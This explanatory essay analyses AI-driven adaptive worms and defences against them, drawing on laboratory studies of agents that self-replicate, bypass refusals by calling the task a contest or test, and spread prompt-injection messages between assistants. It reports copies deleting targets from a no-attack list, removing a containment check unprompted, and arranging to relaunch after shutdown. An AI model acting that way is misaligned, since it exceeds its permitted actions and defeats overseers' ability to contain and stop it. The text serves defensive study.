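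In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) released their worm on a simulated company network of 33 machines, including Linux servers, Windows computers and small devices such as a printer and a camera. They had planted at least one weakness in each machine. Some were well-known software flaws, including the one WannaCry used, and others were mistakes that no patch corrects, such as default passwords.

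The worm used an open-weight model from 2025 that fits on a single large graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that runs most AI models. The harness led the model through fixed phases: find machines, study one, get in, gain administrator privileges, and install a copy that repeats the process. The copies shared any passwords they found and avoided attacking the same target at the same time. The worm was designed so that a copy on a machine with a suitable GPU would run the model there, while a copy on a weaker machine would send its requests to a machine that could run it. The researchers have withheld the code and much of the harness to avoid helping criminals.

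They ran the experiment 15 times, for seven days each, starting from one copy and leaving it alone.

| What the worm did | Machines, on average | Share of the 33 |
|---|---|---|
| Identified the planted weakness | 31.3 | 95% |
| Gained administrator privileges | 23.1 | 70% |
| Installed a running copy of itself | 20.4 | 62% |

The paper lists the middle row as 73.8% of the network, but that is 23.1 divided by the 31.3 machines whose weakness the worm had identified. The correct share is 70%.

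The success rate for single attempts also needs correcting. Guan and colleagues report that 44% of all attempts succeeded, but their results for each machine add up to 337 successes in 996 attempts, or 34%. Averaging the 33 machines' separate rates gives about 45%, so the researchers may have weighted every machine equally, regardless of how many attempts the worm made on it. The worm compromised much more than 34% of the machines because other copies kept retrying those where earlier attempts had failed. But retrying had limits, as the worm gained full control only once in 54 attempts on a machine with the flaw behind the 2017 Equifax breach.

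Two-thirds of the failed exploits contained errors in the attack code, such as a missing quotation mark. In those cases the model had found the weakness and chosen a suitable method but couldn't carry it out. Better models will probably make fewer of these mistakes.

Three of the machines had flaws that became public in April and May 2026, after the model's training had ended. The worm succeeded in 41 of 67 attempts on them (61%), using public information that the researchers had put in its database. This shows that an adaptive worm can turn an advisory into an attack without a new version of the worm, if someone or something keeps the database up to date.

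The 15 runs did not test whether the worm could run on stolen GPUs, because every copy used a pool of 30 GPUs that the researchers shared across all the runs. In a separate test, they gave the agent administrator access to the network's five GPU machines and had it install both the model and a copy of the worm that used it. It succeeded in 22 of 32 attempts. Each part of the design works some of the time, but none of the week-long runs combined them.

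Most of the other conditions favoured the worm. Every machine had an exploitable weakness, none ran security software, and all could reach each other. On a real network, a worm might spend hours on a machine that had nothing to exploit. But the researchers left out anything that would help the worm hide, which a criminal would include.

### How fast it spread

The Toronto worm went from one copy to about 21 in seven days, doubling every 38 hours on average. Slammer doubled every 8.5 seconds, about 16,000 times as fast. The average is a little misleading because the Toronto worm spread at a roughly constant rate at first and then slowed, rather than doubling steadily. It took about five days to reach half the network, or about one new machine every seven hours.

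The shared GPUs may explain the constant rate of spread. In each run, they could handle about ten requests to the model at a time, however many copies of the worm there were. If the copies were waiting for the model, adding more would not have sped up the spread. A worm that captured GPUs as it spread might accelerate, while one that started with a single GPU might be slower than the Toronto worm.

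If the first copy of a worm takes seven hours to infect another machine, defenders have about seven hours to find and disconnect each infected machine if they are to keep R, the number of machines that each one infects, below 1. With Slammer, they had 12 seconds. Seven hours is enough for defenders who already know that a worm is on the network, but they often won't know.

### Other tests of self-replication

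In 2025, AISI tested the separate skills needed for self-replication with RepliBench, a set of 86 tasks. The tasks cover obtaining computing power, copying out a model's weights (the numbers that make up the model), installing them elsewhere and staying there. AISI found that the models of the time were good at dealing with cloud providers but weak at copying themselves onto the rented machines and keeping access. It concluded that they did not yet pose a credible threat of self-replication.

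A year later, Air, Volkov and colleagues at Palisade Research combined the steps in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026). They gave an agent the address of a server with one simple flaw. The agent had to break in, find a login, copy a model and its harness to the server, and start the model there.

| Model directing the attack | Success, excluding refusals | Success, counting refusals as failures |
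|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B (open-weight) | 9 of 47 (19%) | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B (open-weight) | 16 of 48 (33%) | 27% |
| GPT-5.4 | 12 of 36 (33%) | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 2 of 36 (6%) | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 29 of 36 (81%) | 73% |

The Claude and GPT models have no access to their own weights, so they installed Qwen's. The 81% for Opus 4.6 therefore measures how well it installs another model rather than itself. Excluding refusals is reasonable here because an attacker could reword the request until the model agreed.

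In one demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B spread from a machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India after a single prompt. The three copies took 2 hours and 41 minutes, or about 54 minutes each. At a success rate of 33% per copy, three successes in a row would happen about once in 27 tries, so such a chain is possible but not typical. Air and colleagues think the main obstacle outside a laboratory is finding servers that have suitable GPUs and are easy to break into.

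Household devices are easier to find but much less powerful. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) describes Anthropic's experiments with them. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers*, the large open-weight model GLM-5.2 spread an installation to all eight simulated Android devices in four of five trials, and to seven in the other. However, the researchers had left the devices open, and GLM-5.2 ran on a separate server while installing a much smaller model. None of the small models could complete the sequence of steps.

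Fifteen real TV boxes running a mid-sized model together produced only 0.39 tokens a second. At that rate, a million tokens would take a month. *Anthropic предупреждает* (2026), a Russian account of the study, adds that two million infected boxes together would have the computing power of about 40 specialised AI chips. Zhou and Freeman expect small models to match GLM-5.2 on these tests by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at the same rate. A worm built on such small models would probably still need days to double in number.

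Copies of an adaptive worm can also learn from one another. In a simulation, each copy of a small model left notes for its successors about what had worked, and the success rate rose from 45% in the first generation to 84% later. A defence that stops the first copies may therefore be less effective against later ones.

Critics mostly question how much these results add and how urgent they are. *Autonomous AI worms mark a new era of adaptive cyberattacks* (Cheek, 2026) calls the AI worm a confirmation rather than a breakthrough, which seems fair because other researchers had already shown most of its capabilities separately. Varun Chandrasekaran, a computer engineer at the University of Illinois, pointed out that nobody had independently verified Anthropic's work, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Warns Of AI 'Worms' Spreading Across Smart Gadgets* (2026). He thinks people who use AI to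 improve their own attacks are currently the bigger threat. In an interview published by The Standard as *Why AI makes computer worms harder to stop*, Nicolas Papernot, who supervised the Toronto experiment, also stresses that a person has to launch such a worm.

There seems to be no public report of an adaptive worm spreading outside a laboratory. The Google findings that Help Net Security described in November 2026 include agents that break into systems unattended, but no program that copies itself to its victims. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) reviews evidence up to early August and lists adaptive worms only as a laboratory result. A slow worm that got into each machine differently might go unrecognised, unlike Slammer, because it could look like several unrelated break-ins.

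### Worms that spread as text

Some researchers use "AI worm" differently, to mean a message that spreads from one AI assistant to another. Such a message doesn't need to exploit a flaw in the computer's software, because the assistants carry out its instructions.

Suppose an assistant in a company's group chat reads a message that causes it to add an item to its task list. The next morning it reads the list, treats the item as an instruction and posts the message in another chat, where a different assistant reads it. Nobody has clicked on anything, and each assistant has used only the permissions it already had.

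Zha and Wang (2026), in *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, found 31 places in three agent systems where such text could be stored and later return to the model. In 26 of them, the system presented the stored text as part of the user's request, and the assistants were more likely to obey it there. They describe obedience only as "high" or "lower", without giving rates. They also got a message to travel three steps between different systems.

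Patching the operating system does nothing against these worms, and there are no large model files to watch for. Zha and Wang propose blocking an assistant from taking risky actions, such as changing its settings or messaging other agents, after it rereads text it stored from outsiders. They prove that this stops the spread, provided the system correctly tracks which text came from outside.

The rest of this section concerns worms that break into machines.

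### Patches and passwords

The table compares the main defences.

| Defence | What adaptation does to it |
|---|---|
| Patching one flaw | Defeats it as a way to stop the worm |
| Replacing stolen or reused passwords | Mostly spares it |
| Dividing the network into segments | Mostly spares it |
| Filtering for a known pattern | Weakens it |
| Cutting a command channel | Defeats it if the worm makes its own decisions |
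| Shutting off the model at its provider | Defeats it for open-weight models, spares it for hosted ones |
| A stop switch inside the worm | Weakens it, and may defeat it |
| Watching GPUs and large file transfers | Spares it, though a worm can learn to hide |

On the Toronto network, Microsoft's patch against WannaCry would have fixed the vulnerability planted on one machine. The worm took over that machine in 8 of 15 runs, so the patch would have saved an average of about half a machine per run, out of 23.

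Patches still work on the flaws they fix, but defenders now have to fix many more flaws. The headline of Page (2026), *You can't patch your way out of it*, therefore goes too far, and the article reports that not all experts see a reason to panic. Suppose R is 4, so more than 75% of machines must be immune to stop the worm. If the worm has a single exploit and 90% of machines have the patch, the outbreak dies out. If each machine started with five independent weaknesses and owners have fixed each one on 90% of machines, only 59% of machines (0.9⁵) have none left, and the worm keeps spreading. To stop it, owners would have to fix each weakness on more than 94% of machines. This assumes that the worm can use any weakness it finds, which is too pessimistic for a worm that fails in two attempts out of three.

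Passwords mattered more than any one patch in the Toronto runs. The planted weakness in five of the machines was a password that the worm could find elsewhere on the network. It took over those five 58 times, or about four per run. Giving every machine its own password would therefore have helped roughly seven times as much as the WannaCry patch, and even an adaptive worm can't log in with a password that has been cancelled.

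The timing of a password change matters, however, as one accident showed. Guan and colleagues had mistakenly packed a file of the network's administrator passwords into the worm. The copies found the passwords, shared them and spread very quickly. After 80 hours the researchers stopped every copy except one they had overlooked, which still had the passwords and infected much of the network again. (The researchers left this run out of their results.) Changing the passwords would have made the surviving copy's list useless, but only if the new ones were not stored where the worm could read them.

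### Segments and filters

Segmentation divides a network into parts and allows only necessary traffic between them. This limits which machines a worm can reach, whatever attack it devises, so segmentation remains nearly as useful against worms that adapt. The Toronto network had no segments, which Guan and colleagues describe as the worst case for defenders.

Segments don't have to be perfectly separate to stop a worm. Suppose that each infected office computer infects an average of 0.5 other office computers and 0.6 servers, and each infected server infects an average of 0.5 other servers and 0.6 office computers. A worm confined to either group would die out, but across both groups R is 1.1, so it can keep spreading. Blocking half the infections between the groups lowers R to 0.8. Matsuoka gives a similar example for groups of AI agents, in which isolation and limits on stored instructions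 lower R from 1.092 to 0.381.

An adaptive worm can look for ways to cross from one network segment to another. It might attack the machine that separates them, or log in over a permitted connection with a stolen password. A fixed worm like Slammer could do neither. Segmentation therefore works best if the machines that enforce it are well protected and don't share passwords with the rest of the network.

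Filters for known patterns are much less useful against a worm that can write a different attack for each machine. Some of the Toronto worm's behaviour was still recognisable, such as the way it contacted its copies, but the researchers had not tried to disguise this behaviour.

Blocking all traffic from infected machines doesn't depend on a pattern, and internet providers can do it for household devices by isolating infected customers. *Anthropic предупреждает* gives the example of Mirai, a botnet of cameras and other small devices, where 92% of the infections disappeared within 14 days. If the decline was steady, Mirai infections halved about every four days, while Conficker infections took 77 weeks to halve. The same account mentions the United Kingdom's ban on default passwords for such devices. Anthropic's researchers expect AI botnets to adapt to some of these measures.

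### Command channels and model providers

Conficker's defenders cut the worm off from its operator, but this would not stop the Toronto worm, which does not need commands. An adaptive worm could also choose what to steal or damage without instructions, so leaving a copy on a machine would be much more dangerous than leaving Conficker there.

Many copies would still depend on a network connection, because a copy on a machine without a GPU has to query a model running elsewhere. Blocking that connection is the closest equivalent to cutting Conficker's command channel. It also stops the copy from planning attacks and from working out what to do with the machine it has infected.

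Guan and colleagues write that their worm has no single point of failure, because copies can switch to another infected GPU machine. The 15 main runs did not test this, because every request passed through the first infected machine on its way to the shared pool. Disconnecting that machine would have left all the other copies without a model. A worm that had captured several GPUs would be harder to disable, but defenders could still do it by finding them all.

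If a worm uses a hosted model, the provider can close the account. Help Net Security describes a botnet that used leaked credentials to send millions of requests to AI models until the credentials were revoked about 24 hours later. Revoking them worked, but at its early pace the Toronto worm could have infected three machines in that time. A commenter on *personality self replicators*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that an agent that copies only its instructions, not a model, can easily switch models. If one provider refused to serve it, it might just move to another.

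If a worm runs an open-weight model on its victims' machines, no provider can stop it by closing an account, and the model's refusals are a weak obstacle. In the first round of the Palisade tests, Qwen3.5-122B refused 62% of the requests, but describing the task as a contest or a safety test could get around the refusals. Some agents in the same tests downloaded the model from Hugging Face instead of copying it from the machine they were on. Such a site could block suspicious downloads, but a worm that carries its own copy of the model would not need the site.

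### Stop switches

WannaCry's accidental stop switch worked because no copy could change the program. The Toronto worm could change its own code, and sometimes did.

The researchers had given the worm a list of addresses it must not attack, and several times a copy deleted its next target from the list. They had also added a check that made the worm quit if it was running outside the test environment. Because of a mistake, the check failed on two of the operating systems inside the environment, so new copies quit there as well. The copy that had installed them read the error message, removed the check without being told to, and tried again successfully.

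None of these copies got out, because software on the physical computers running the simulated ones blocked all traffic to the internet, and the worm had no access to that software. Guan and colleagues made this a rule: "containment enforcement must reside in a privilege domain the agent cannot reach". A privilege domain is a part of the system with its own access rights. The rule also applies to a company that gives an agent ordinary work. If the agent can edit its own settings, an instruction there is a weak limit, but a firewall on another machine still works.

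A built-in switch could still stop an adaptive worm if it stopped every copy at once, leaving none to edit the code. WannaCry's domain came close to doing this for new infections. The Toronto researchers' check failed because it stopped only the new copies, and one older copy they had overlooked was enough to repair them.

Killing a copy may not be enough either. In two runs, a copy set the computer to relaunch it if anyone shut it down. Rebooting a machine removed Code Red, but it would bring back a copy like this.

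### Graphics processors and large file transfers

An adaptive worm that carries its own model is far larger than older worms. Slammer fitted into 404 bytes, while Air and colleagues' agents had to move about 119 gigabytes to install the larger Qwen model, which takes at least 16 minutes on a connection of one gigabit a second. The model then keeps the victim's GPU busy. Defenders can watch for both the transfer and the GPU activity without knowing how the worm got in.

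A transfer of that size would be very unusual at a firm like Dunmore Joinery, but a worm would not need to make one if, as is presumably the case, Dunmore's one server has no large GPU to run the model. The worm would install only its own small program and send questions to a model elsewhere. Defenders would then have to notice a few pages of text leaving the network, which is much harder than noticing a large transfer.

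Machines with large GPUs often belong to companies and laboratories that move models around every day. Air and colleagues add that their agents transferred the files by several methods and set up each copy differently, so no single pattern would catch them all. They also cite a median of 10 days for companies to detect an intrusion. The Toronto worm's entire run was shorter than that, and Air and colleagues' agents needed less than an hour per copy.

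However, networks usually have far fewer GPU machines to watch than ordinary ones. The Toronto network had five out of 33. An owner could list the programs allowed to use each GPU and investigate any others that use it. The owner should keep the log of GPU use on a separate machine, because a worm with administrator privileges could alter the GPU machine's own logs.
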